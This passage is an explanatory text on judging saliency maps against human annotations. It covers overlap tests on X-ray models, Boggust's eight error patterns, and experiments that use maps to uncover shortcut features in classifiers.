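Sadanandan and Behzadan ran Grad-CAM on two ordinary X-ray classifiers to show that their overlap tests can detect a good map. Both classifiers' maps fit the radiologists' outlines better than they fit shuffled outlines. But the classifiers differ less from the question-answering models than the paper suggests. On one measure of overlap, the advantage over shuffled outlines was 0.074 for one of the classifiers and 0.107 for the attention of a fine-tuned MedGemma.

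The study also includes a test that needs human boxes but no saliency map. The researchers covered the region radiologists had boxed and compared the effect on CheXagent, a chest X-ray model, with the effect of covering a random region of the same size. On one dataset, covering the boxed region had a much larger effect, but on another the difference could have been due to chance. Researchers could run the same test on chihuahua images to check directly whether a classifier relies on the region people marked.

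### Grading the classifier instead of the map

Once other tests have shown that a map is faithful, only the left column of the husky table applies. A mismatch between the map and the human heatmap then means that the classifier used something people didn't mark, so the heatmap can be used to judge the classifier instead of the map.

Boggust and colleagues sort pictures into eight patterns for this purpose, according to whether the label is correct and how the shaded region overlaps with the human one:

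| Pattern | Label | Overlap | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human aligned | Correct | The regions nearly coincide | A trailer truck, with the truck shaded |
| Sufficient subset | Correct | Only part of the human region is shaded | A tractor, recognised by its tyre |
| Sufficient context | Correct | Hardly any | A snowmobile, recognised by the rider's helmet |
| Context dependent | Correct | The human region and its surroundings are shaded | A streetcar, with its tracks |
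| Confuser | Wrong | The regions nearly coincide | A moped labelled "motor scooter" |
| Insufficient subset | Wrong | Only part of the human region is shaded | Dogs in a shopping cart, labelled "whippet" instead of "shopping cart" |
| Distractor | Wrong | Hardly any | A moped in front of a church, labelled "church" |
| Context confusion | Wrong | The human region and its surroundings are shaded | A truck beside a field, labelled "harvester" |

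The patterns suggest different responses. The network's classification of a moped as a motor scooter suggests that the label is ambiguous. Its reliance on a helmet to identify a snowmobile suggests a shortcut that could fail when the snowmobile is parked with no rider.

The dermatologist used these patterns to judge the skin cancer network. In a series of correctly labelled harmless lesions, the maps shaded coloured objects next to the lesion. Such objects appeared only in pictures of harmless lesions, so the network could use them as a shortcut and label a cancer harmless if one appeared next to it. After seeing how many such pictures there were, the dermatologist said, "I would discard the model." Nobody had checked whether the maps, which came from LIME, were faithful to this network. The researchers could have painted over the coloured objects and seen whether the network's label changed.

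Bang and colleagues did verify the shortcut in one experiment. They added a coloured square to the corner of pictures of handwritten digits and trained two networks, one with colours that always revealed the digit and the other with random colours. On pictures with revealing colours, the two networks had accuracies of 99.6% and 98.1%, so the shortcut was not apparent from accuracy, but it was from the saliency maps. The maps peaked on the digit in 70% of pictures for the network trained with random colours, and in only 5% for the network trained with revealing colours. When the researchers randomised the colours, the latter network's accuracy fell to 46.1%, which confirmed that it relied on the square, as its maps had indicated.

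They repeated the comparison with a smile detector whose training pictures mostly showed black-haired people smiling and blond people not smiling. It was 93.6% accurate on similar pictures and 66.2% accurate on balanced ones, and the peak of its maps never fell on the mouth. For a detector trained on balanced pictures, the peak fell on the mouth in 26% of pictures. But copy B, one of the three smile detectors that differed in the features they used, was also trained on balanced pictures, and its peak fell on the mouth in only 0.2% of pictures. A score near zero is therefore a reason to investigate a classifier, but it doesn't prove that the classifier is biased.

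Comparisons between classifiers need the same caution. Bang and colleagues scored 195 ImageNet models against the dataset's boxes. The average IoU ranged from 0 to 0.2 with plain gradients and from 0.1 to 0.6 with Grad-CAM, so models' scores are comparable only when they come from the same saliency method. Transformers scored lower than convolutional networks, partly because their plain-gradient maps are blocky. Agreement with the boxes was low for some accurate models and high for some inaccurate ones. Models with higher agreement were also no better at learning a new set of classes from one example each, though one might have expected them to be if they had learned to see objects as people do.

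### When people have to accept the map

Plausibility still matters if someone has to understand a map and act on it. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, lists plausibility as a desirable quality because it helps people accept and interpret explanations. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) makes the stronger claim that an explanation must be plausible to be intelligible, and intelligible to be useful.

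The wolf and husky experiment is a counterexample to the stronger claim. Snow is an implausible reason to call an animal a wolf, but the maps that highlighted it were easy to understand, and they led most of the students who had trusted the classifier to stop trusting it. People needed to see what the map highlighted, but they didn't have to agree with it.

The weaker claim is compatible with caring about faithfulness if plausibility only decides between maps that have passed the other tests. Two methods may do equally well when researchers delete the highlighted pixels, while one highlights scattered dots and the other a connected patch. Choosing the patch then loses no accuracy. The people who will use the maps should judge their plausibility, since *From Plausible to Actionable* argues that the ability to judge an explanation depends on expertise. For chest X-rays, that means asking radiologists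 rather than paid crowd workers.
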